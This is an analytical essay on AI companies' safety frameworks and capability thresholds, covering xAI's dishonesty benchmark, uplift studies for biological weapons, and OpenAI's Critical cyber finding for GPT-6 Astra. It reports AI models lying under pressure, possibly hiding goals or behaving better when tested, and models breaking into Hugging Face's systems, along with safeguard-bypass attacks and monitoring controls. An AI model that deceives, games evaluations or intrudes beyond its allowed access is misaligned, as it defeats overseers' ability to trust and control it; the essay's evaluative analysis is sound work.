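Real testers don't know their error rates this precisely. To measure how often a test misses dangerous models, they would need models they already knew were dangerous. Instead, they have to rely on the test's validity, the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. The Forum acknowledges that the validity of benchmarks is "often under-assessed". For example, testers often measure hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find hidden text, but these exercises cover only part of what a real attacker does. Similarly, biology benchmarks don't test whether an attacker could obtain restricted materials.

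Putting a number on a threshold doesn't solve this problem. Before deploying a model, xAI (2025) required it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK benchmark.

The limit on restricted questions applies to the model's refusals, which are a safeguard, and its meaning depends on which questions xAI put in the test. It also counts only one attempt per question. Suppose a model answers 4% of the time, which is within the limit, and a user tries 20 rewordings of a question. If each has an independent 4% chance of success, the user's chance of getting at least one answer is $1 - 0.96^{20}$, or about 56%. A user who finds one wording that always works doesn't need repeated attempts.

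MASK compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on LessWrong, gives an example. The model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo in 2022, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. Testers separately ask the model, without the role, whether living mammoths can be found there, and the model has lied if its two answers conflict.

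xAI used this benchmark as its threshold for loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The critique's author objects that a model's willingness to lie when its instructions push it to has little to do with whether it would pursue goals of its own. A model with secret goals might be scrupulously honest in order to win trust. Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it than they otherwise would.

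The 50% limit was also lax. Evasive answers don't count as dishonest, so a model could lie on 49% of the questions, evade the rest and pass. This is plausible, since an older model, Grok 2, lied on 63% of the questions and answered only 14% honestly.

xAI did not keep to the limit. In August 2025, within a week of adopting it, the company released a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025). xAI explained that it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the result raised no serious concern. The rule had no exception for coding models.

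Later models scored much lower, partly because the test changed. On a modified version, xAI reported rates of 43% for Grok 4 and 27% for Grok 4.20. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) then introduced "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. Grok 4.6 scored 1.9%. The new grading is probably fairer, since few people would call the mammoth answer a lie if an actor gave it. But these figures don't show how much of the drop from 27% is due to greater honesty and how much to the new grading. A 50% limit would also be useless on a test where the company's models now score below 2%.

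The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June drops both limits and sets no new number for restricted questions or dishonesty. The company now promises "appropriate safety margins", without giving their size, and says its final decision will reflect "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Dropping two poor measures is defensible, but xAI has not published better ones.

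### Weak elicitation and saturated tests

A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. To draw out a model's full ability, which is called elicitation, testers may ask it to reason step by step, give it tools, or let it make several attempts and keep the best. The gains can be large. A model that solves a problem on 20% of independent attempts has about an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. An attacker who can tell a working answer from a failed one benefits from that higher chance, so a tester who allows only one attempt badly underestimates the danger.

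Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had not used basic techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models' capabilities, and it began to track such gaps.

Testers can always try harder, so they need a way to decide when to stop. The Forum suggests matching the effort a realistic attacker would make, using techniques that attacker could get. Testers should also separate faults that are easy to fix, such as a badly configured tool, from real limits on ability. Even then, a finding that a model has not crossed a threshold needs an expiry date, because people keep finding better prompts and tools after a model's release and can combine it with another model that makes up for its weaknesses.

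High scores are weak evidence when a test is saturated, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a test flags 95% of models that are over the threshold and 90% of models that are under it. A flag would raise the experts' 20% estimate only to 21%.

Anthropic describes its biology testing in similar terms. Its models now pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available.

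### Safety margins

A company can allow for these errors by acting before a model reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a sixfold scaling buffer. A model that passed the warning tests was supposed to remain below the threshold even with six times as much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). If effective compute grew fourfold a year, that buffer would give about 15 months' warning.

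To establish the buffer, however, testers have to predict what a model could do with six times the effective compute. In October 2024 Anthropic said that its techniques could not produce such predictions with confidence. It therefore had no reliable way to check whether it had achieved the buffer. It also said that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied instead on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions in future.

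Google DeepMind built its policy around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. In April 2026, version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added lower Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. These are meant to help the company spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner, according to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* by Flynn, King and Dragan (2025).

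If a model reaches the tracked level first, the company gets a warning without having to predict how ability grows with compute. But nobody has measured the distance between the two levels, and a quickly improving model could pass both between rounds of testing. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but finds that the company still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

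### Twelve companies' frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria in four areas that counted equally, from 0% if the policy did not mention a practice to 100% if it met the highest standard. Two researchers scored the policies first, and two more reviewed the scores for consistency.

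Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the overall score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
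| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Even the companies' best existing practices score lowest in risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, so companies can't fix this area by copying one another. No company stated how much risk it would tolerate as a combination of severity and probability. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds. Almost none had a process for discovering kinds of risk they hadn't already listed, and the median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

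The low scores partly reflect the standard, which the researchers describe as aspirational. They assessed only companies' written policies, so a careful company with a brief policy could score lower than a careless one with a long policy. They also gave credit for having a threshold without judging whether it was too high.

Some scores are open to dispute. The researchers write that no company specified a measurable threshold for safeguards against misuse, which seems to conflict with xAI's 1-in-20 limit. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The broad finding that thresholds are vague and tolerances are missing seems sound, but the exact ranking seems less reliable. Meta beats Google DeepMind here by 21% to 20%, while AI Lab Watch's assessment puts Google DeepMind well ahead.

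### From fixed tests to arguments

The policy that earned Anthropic its 34% is no longer in force. Since February 2026 Anthropic has put more weight on Risk Reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months. In these it uses a model's abilities, the threat models and the safeguards to argue for an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic was already moving in this direction in late 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared company policies. The institute noted that Anthropic gave no clear mapping from its thresholds to specific tests and preferred the flexibility of written arguments.

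The first of Anthropic's two main reasons for the rewrite is about evidence. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear moment that persuaded other companies and governments to act. Instead, models entered a "zone of ambiguity" in which it could not tell whether they had crossed a threshold. It applied the safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain, it had a weak case for asking anyone else to do so.

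The other reason is that the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to put in place. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher standards so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

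Ambiguous tests are a good reason to consider more kinds of evidence, but Anthropic needs the argument from cost to justify weakening what it promises to do when the evidence is worrying. Someone could therefore reasonably welcome the Risk Reports and still object to the weaker commitment to pause.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and solid evaluations, but urges it to reverse its retreat on pauses and adopt quantitative thresholds tied to risk. Stelling and colleagues did not score the new policy, but they make a more general case for explicit limits. They argue that when a company leaves the acceptable level of risk to its own discretion, outsiders can't predict its decisions or tell whether it has kept its commitments. A stated limit also lets outsiders see when the company weakens its standards.

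xAI's experience supports both sides. MASK was a poor test of loss of control, and a model that met the limit could still have been dangerous. Yet anyone could compare 71.9% with 50% and see that xAI had broken its own rule. Nobody outside the company could do the same with an "overall judgment".

A company that commits to fixed tests can't respond to evidence it didn't foresee, and it may end up training models to pass the tests. Relying on arguments instead lets it use all the evidence, but then it decides what counts after seeing the results, and it wants to sell the model. It can reduce that problem by stating beforehand which results would change its conclusion and by letting critics examine the argument.

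In certain circumstances, Anthropic's policy requires outside experts to review a version of its Risk Reports with few or no redactions. When the company announced the policy in February, its models did not yet require such a review, though it was running pilots. An April amendment lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, request reviews and approve the reviewers the company selects.

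## Thresholds for helping people make chemical or biological weapons

The thresholds for chemical and biological weapons mostly concern uplift, the extra chance of success that a person gains from using a model. A model gives no uplift by reciting something that the same person would have found in a library. To measure uplift, testers therefore need people who work without the model as well as people who work with it:

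$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success with the model}) - P(\text{success at baseline})$$

Many researchers report the ratio of the two chances instead of the difference, and the choice can reverse a decision. Take two weapons, with invented numbers:

| | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult weapon | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 5 |
| Easier weapon | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 1.5 |

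A company that acts when a model at least doubles the chance of success would act only on the difficult weapon, while one that acts when a model adds at least five percentage points would act only on the easier one. If ten groups a year attempt each weapon, the model adds one successful attack a year with the easier weapon and one every 25 years with the difficult one. So if the weapons do equal harm, the percentage-point increase is a better guide than the ratio. If the difficult weapon kills 100 times as many people per attack, it becomes the greater danger because of that additional harm rather than the ratio.

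The ratio is more useful for applying a test result to a real attack. Testers have to use an easier, harmless task, which perhaps 40% of people complete unaided. Suppose a model raises that to 60%, and a real attack would succeed one time in a thousand without the model. The model might multiply the real attack's chance of success by about 1.5, although this is only a guess, but it shouldn't be expected to add 20 percentage points. Help with the easy parts may be worthless if people still fail at the hard parts.

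### The current wordings

OpenAI has a High and a Critical threshold. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, has one threshold for non-novel weapons and another for novel ones.

| Threshold | Who uses the model | What the model makes possible | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | anyone with a basic relevant technical background | creating known biological or chemical threats | tools of 2021 |
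| OpenAI, Critical | an expert, or nobody | an expert develops a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model and its equipment produce a regulated or novel biological threat unaided | none stated |
| Anthropic, non-novel | people with basic technical backgrounds | making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | none stated |
| Anthropic, novel | a well-resourced team | designing and deploying a weapon, work that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist | best AI models of 2023 |

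The wording of OpenAI's High threshold covers creating a threat but not deploying it. The threat model OpenAI used in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is broader, covering novices who acquire or create a known biological threat and then deploy it. This is close to Anthropic's version.

OpenAI gives chemistry less attention than the name of its category suggests. The part of the Critical threshold about a model working unaided applies only to biological threats. OpenAI also prioritizes biology tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category, because biological threats can be more severe. It might therefore fail to notice a model that was unusually good at chemistry.

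Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) required participants in the biology and chemistry parts of its study to have passed at least one college course in the subject, but excluded anyone who had completed a major in it. A biology graduate would therefore fit Anthropic's description but be excluded from the study's biology group.

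OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, so it is in effect comparing a model with search engines and textbooks. Testers usually approximate this by giving the comparison group internet access but blocking chatbots. Some developers also use a much later baseline. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared the new model Beam with Kimi K3, a rival open model, as aids to novices planning a biological attack. Beam appeared slightly safer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Such a trial can help estimate how much a release would add to existing dangers, but a baseline that moves with rival models permits risk creep, in which danger builds up over many releases.

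Neither company puts a number on "significant" or "meaningful" help. Gupta and colleagues look for "material" uplift, which must be both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Both conditions are necessary because a very large trial can detect a trivial effect, and a very small trial can miss a dangerous one.

**Harm comparable to COVID-19.** This comparison applies only to Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold. It is a very high bar because the pandemic killed millions of people. Anthropic does not define "catastrophic" for known weapons. Gupta and colleagues used scenarios with at least 100 casualties, so a company could accept their result and still deny that it applies to its own threshold.

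### What Anthropic changed in May 2026

Anthropic rewrote its novel-weapons threshold on 26 May 2026, saying it wanted "to better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' record of the change, *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". To meet the new threshold, a model must be able to functionally replace a scarce specialist for the whole job, from designing the weapon to spreading it. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities.

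On a plain reading, the new threshold is harder to reach than the old one, because a model could save a team with expert support months of work and still be unable to replace the specialist. Anthropic called the change a clarification, and the new wording does name the bottleneck, which the old wording did not.

The change matters because some models were already hard to classify. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) collects developers' assessments of their own models. For one 2026 model, Anthropic found it "less clear" than before that it could rule out the model having crossed the novel-weapons threshold. For another, it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, because no plan in its trial was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

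If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic commits to fairly modest steps. It would extend its existing protections to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to an attack and send policymakers recommendations for detecting them early. Anthropic thinks the danger probably calls for much stronger security, but it includes that only in its recommendations to the whole industry.

### Studies of written plans and answers

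In most uplift studies, people write plans or answer questions. An early example from RAND, a research institute, used models from the summer of 2023 and found no significant difference between teams with and without them.

OpenAI ran a larger test before it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It recruited experienced testers with no background in biosafety, then contractors from scientific fields other than biology. Each person took two one-hour quizzes about creating biological threats, one using only search engines and the other using ChatGPT agent as well. On one topic, the average score was 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, it was 36.9% with ChatGPT agent and 37.8% without it. Each group had between 33 and 48 people.

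Given OpenAI's published margins of error, the true effect could be anywhere from about 3 points worse to 15 points better on the first topic, and from 13 worse to 11 better on the second. OpenAI had designed the test to detect only a large effect. Participants also used a pre-release version of the product itself, and OpenAI treats the result as evidence about its safeguards. The scores may be low because the safeguards blocked some answers, so they are weak evidence about the underlying model.

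*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much bigger effect. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked through difficult biology questions, alternating between tasks with and without language models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer computer tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Most of this group completed one task each.

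The headline result, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so novices with models were still wrong more than four times in five.

Novices using models outscored experts on three of the four question sets that experts had also answered. The comparison may overstate the novices' advantage, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. More importantly, the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities. The written results come from only a small number of people, which is a weakness even though each person answered many questions.

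Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tried to measure separately how much a model helps people create an attack plan and how much it helps them improve one. One group planned with the model from the start. A second planned without it, and a third planned without it on the first day, then used it to revise the plan on the second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them. The researchers compared the groups to measure help with creating a plan, and compared the third group's two drafts to measure help with improving one.

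The graders sometimes rated the plans' instructions as good as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, not for chemical or biological ones. Answers that sound expert may not provide material uplift, because people may already be able to find the same information or may be unable to turn good instructions into a workable plan.

These studies improve on much of what came before. The review *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes earlier work by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples, missing comparison groups and inconsistent methods. But even with a perfect plan, someone still has to carry it out.

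### Studies in the laboratory

In a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a harmless three-day procedure (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five could use only the internet. Three of the five with the model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still occur about one time in four.

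The paper gives totals of four and three after the second attempts, although its description of those attempts implies four and two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. The researchers treat the pilot mainly as a lesson in how to run such studies.

The best evidence comes from a trial of 153 people run by the research group Active Site in summer 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but not chatbots, while the other could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together simulated rebuilding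 a virus from its genetic sequence. The people judging the results didn't know who had used a model.

The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with model access cutting the success rate to about a quarter, multiplying it by about 2.6, or anything in between.

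The difference in success rates is more informative, and a standard calculation from the same counts gives an interval from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. Biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted that models would raise success from 12% to 27%, a gain of 15 points. A gain that large looks very unlikely for these people, tasks and models. But a doubling from a low base remains quite possible, and the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

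There were signs of smaller benefits. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, a higher share of the model group than of the others reached the stage. When the researchers pooled the tasks after seeing the results, they estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

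The trial is decent evidence that language models gave novices modest help in the laboratory in mid-2025, and good evidence that the help was not very large.

### The precautions of 2025

The companies had to act before these laboratory results existed. Anthropic was the first, turning on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 although it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. It had earlier established that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold not to need them, but warned that later models might be different. Zhang and colleagues report that one factor in the Opus 4 decision was Anthropic's own trials, in which novices got notable help with acquiring biological weapons.

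Anthropic started preparing its Level 3 protections before it knew that any model would need them, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The protections included filters for a narrow class of requests and answers about weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which would slow a thief because the model is a very large file. Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if it found that the model was below the threshold. In its current policy, the company instead promises to maintain or improve them.

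OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its users. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but its earlier models had been close to the High threshold and this one was a little better. OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could take a model past the threshold even if no single one looked important. That seems right, because a company that compared each model only with the last one might never see a reason to act.

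Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk. It said the model could therefore give novices meaningful help, but OpenAI had not established that. OpenAI soon used the same precautionary reasoning for GPT-5's thinking model.

Once OpenAI had assumed the model was dangerous, its case for release depended on the safeguards. It trained the model to refuse, screened all the product's traffic with two layers of AI monitoring, and banned users who sought help with weapons. On deliberately difficult examples, the second monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous content, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. British government testers found seven attacks that worked across many requests, and OpenAI then blocked those attacks.

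Before release, OpenAI also added safeguards against the model helping experts with known threats, a danger that neither of its thresholds covers. The specialists it consulted were worried about this.

### Whether missing skills keep novices safe

Critics of these precautions can point to the laboratory results. Much of biology depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and struggle to write down. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) considers the lack of it a significant barrier for non-experts, even when AI gives them the information. Experts who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI thought that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, and that its mistakes could make somewhat experienced users waste months of work and thousands of dollars. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language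 model.

This objection is serious, and it explains why high scores on biology questions have been a poor guide. But the barrier is higher for some tasks than for others. The researchers expected beginners to struggle to keep cells alive, because people usually learn this from a mentor, yet more than half of those without a model succeeded. Five people completed the entire core sequence using only the internet.

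The participants may also have used the models badly. They had only four hours of training in using them, and two in five never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Better training might help, though the participants who used the models most did no better at keeping cells alive than those who used them least.

A more important gap is that the trial left out the people covered by Anthropic's threshold who are probably the most dangerous. The threshold includes biology graduates, some of whom will have spent far more than two weeks in a laboratory, and the trial excluded anyone with that much relevant experience. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers.

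Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one continuous project. METR (2026), written by one of the trial's co-authors, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real-world effect, but still regards the result as a reason to think the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had believed.

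The objection is therefore strongest against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn a complete beginner into a weapon-maker. It is a much weaker reason to remove safeguards from today's models, because both laboratory trials used models that developers have long since replaced, and neither tested people with real laboratory experience.

Trials are slow compared with the pace of new model releases. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of work, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR suggests running trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers apply to each model. It also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that the safeguards are needed. If a later trial finds a large effect, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but not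 on one that people have already downloaded. Trials of downloadable models therefore have to come before release.

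## Thresholds for carrying out cyberattacks

Cyber tests can come much closer to the harmful act itself than biology tests can, because testers can let a model attack a real web browser on an isolated computer but can't let a novice grow a dangerous virus to find out whether a model helps. Cyber tests also don't need human participants if the threshold concerns what a model does alone. OpenAI had both advantages in the summer of 2026, when it judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first time it had placed a model at that level. Even so, the decision depended heavily on how OpenAI interpreted a few words in its own threshold.

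In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a program that uses one. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, so they have had no time to fix it. A hardened system is one whose makers or owners have added protections and closed off weak points.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI places a model at the High level if it removes bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out. The model could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The main danger at this level is many more attacks of the kinds that already happen. At the Critical level, OpenAI fears unprecedented attacks, such as one person using a model to break into military or industrial systems,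 or into OpenAI itself.

A model reaches the Critical level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find zero-days "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them, all "without human intervention". The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when a user gives it only a general goal.

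Finding unknown software flaws and carrying out an attack on a well-defended organization are different skills. A model might be very good at finding flaws in browsers but unable to move through a company's network unnoticed. Another might get into a well-defended bank through a new kind of deception, without using any unknown flaw in the bank's software.

OpenAI doesn't define the main terms in the discovery condition, and each has a demanding and a lenient reading:

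| Words | Demanding reading | Lenient reading | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "many" | most systems, of several kinds | a handful | a list of systems drawn up before testing, and the number that the model must break |
| "hardened" | the current official release with every recommended protection switched on | an ordinary, up-to-date installation | a checklist of protections for testers to verify |
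| "critical systems" | power grids, hospitals, banks | software that such places depend on | a list of qualifying systems |
| "all severity levels" | flaws of every grade, from minor to most serious | flaws up to and including the most serious | a named grading scale and a required result at each grade |
| "without human intervention" | nobody does anything after the first instruction | people may redirect the model but give it no expertise | a log of every human message, and a rule about which ones count |

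The lenient reading of "all severity levels" is more sensible than the demanding one here, because a model that can find the most serious flaws is no less dangerous if it overlooks minor ones.

OpenAI's plain-language summary of the threshold leans towards the lenient readings. It describes Astra as able to attack many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". Someone who stepped in twice during a two-day attack would be intervening, but not guiding each step. The summary also leaves out severity.

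### What the tests found

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from a few days of test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability. It announced this the next day and quoted both conditions, but didn't say which Astra might meet. It then ran more tests and announced on 1 September that Astra had met the threshold.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The benchmark contains 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. For each one, the model receives a description of the flaw and the code that fixed it. It has five attempts and gets full marks if any of them lets it run code of its choosing. Because the model is told about the flaw, a perfect score doesn't show that it can discover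 a zero-day.

OpenAI acknowledged that contamination, which occurs when test material appears in a model's training data, may also have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to build an exploit from the intended vulnerability, then recalled a different published one and succeeded with that. Recalling published vulnerabilities is a dangerous ability against computers that haven't been updated, but it is little help against a hardened system.

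OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 high-severity V8 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. It also found and exploited two zero-days that weren't part of the test. Memorization is thus an unlikely explanation for Astra's success, though all 20 flaws are in one product. OpenAI will also have to keep renewing the set, because later models' training data may include these flaws.

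The strongest evidence came from longer tests on real products that OpenAI has not named. Astra received the products' source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but not suggest ideas or tell the model where to look.

Astra produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the released product. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to find several previously unknown flaws and get from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine.

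Irregular, an outside company, also found large gains. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved none of the seven tasks in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Seven tasks are too few to show that Astra can't do such work, because a model with a one-in-three chance of solving each would fail all seven about 6% of the time.

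Irregular and OpenAI may have meant different things by "hardened". In Irregular's browser test, the sandbox that confines web pages was switched off, so Astra's exploit would not have fully compromised a normally configured browser. OpenAI reports that Astra got past the sandbox and also succeeded against the official release. The amount of testing effort could also matter, since a tester who stopped after a day would have missed OpenAI's browser result.

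### How much OpenAI had to judge

These results support the discovery condition, which OpenAI designed its expert-led tests to assess. In both reported tests, Astra built a working exploit from previously unknown flaws.

The evidence for the campaign condition is weaker. Irregular also ran ten simulated multi-stage operations. Astra completed nine at least once and averaged a 59% success rate, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in shorter tests of evasion it succeeded only 52% of the time, about the same as Sol, and an intruder who can't reliably evade defences may be stopped early. Neither company reports that Astra devised a novel strategy and carried out a whole attack against a hardened target.

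Whether Astra can break "many" systems is an inference from a few cases. OpenAI describes two expert-led tests in detail, and Astra succeeded in both. If it could break only half of all comparable systems, it would still succeed on two randomly chosen ones a quarter of the time. By the usual 5% standard, it would take five successes in a row to show that it could break more than half:

$$0.5^4 \approx 6\%, \qquad 0.5^5 \approx 3\%.$$

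OpenAI had reason to choose browsers and operating systems as targets, however. They are among the most heavily defended software in common use, so a model that can break them can probably break much else. Irregular's tests also covered zero-days in a widely used database system and a mobile device, though not with full protections in place.

The other terms needed judgement too. OpenAI doesn't break down Astra's zero-days by severity. In the browser test, people noticed that the target was too weak and gave the model a new one, but they contributed no technical ideas. The test therefore meets the lenient reading of "without human intervention", but only the operating-system test clearly meets the demanding one.

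OpenAI published the scores on its biology tests that would suggest a model had crossed a threshold. It described its cyber results but gave no such score for the Critical level, so outsiders could not have predicted the company's finding from the numbers.

OpenAI was probably right to find that Astra had met the threshold, because wrongly clearing such a model would be worse than protecting it unnecessarily. But the threshold's wording would have let a less cautious company reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. That company could have argued that two products are not "many" and cited Irregular's finding about fully hardened targets.

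### What OpenAI halted

Under OpenAI's written rule, the company should halt further development after a Critical finding until it has specified Critical-level safeguards. The 2023 version similarly let OpenAI develop a model further only if the model's risk was High or below after safeguards.

OpenAI's actual response overlapped with its response to an incident in July, when other OpenAI models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. The following list combines what OpenAI disclosed on 18 August with its later statements:

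| What OpenAI paused | Reason | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | the July incident | one workload at a time, after security changes |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, including some of Astra's | to secure research systems and extend monitoring after the incident | after two weeks |
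| Larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra | to set higher safety and security standards first | OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August |
| Astra work that didn't meet the new controls | OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability | in stages; many workloads were still paused on 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | none given separately | still paused on 1 September |

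OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause to the incident, so the threshold alone might not have caused it. The stricter controls on Astra work are more clearly a result of the threshold. They included monitoring whenever the model used tools. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages OpenAI's staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

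OpenAI argued that its safeguards had to stay ahead of its models even before release, because developing and testing capable models is itself risky. Astra's results in an internal test support this. On software similar to that in OpenAI's own systems, Astra completed 10 of 22 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed one. OpenAI says it has further layers of protection behind such software, but a company that waited until release to add safeguards would already be running a model that could attack some of its defences.

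This was a serious slowdown, but OpenAI continued smaller training runs and Astra work that met the new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber concerns. Later in August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking precautions, but that "neither is stopping".

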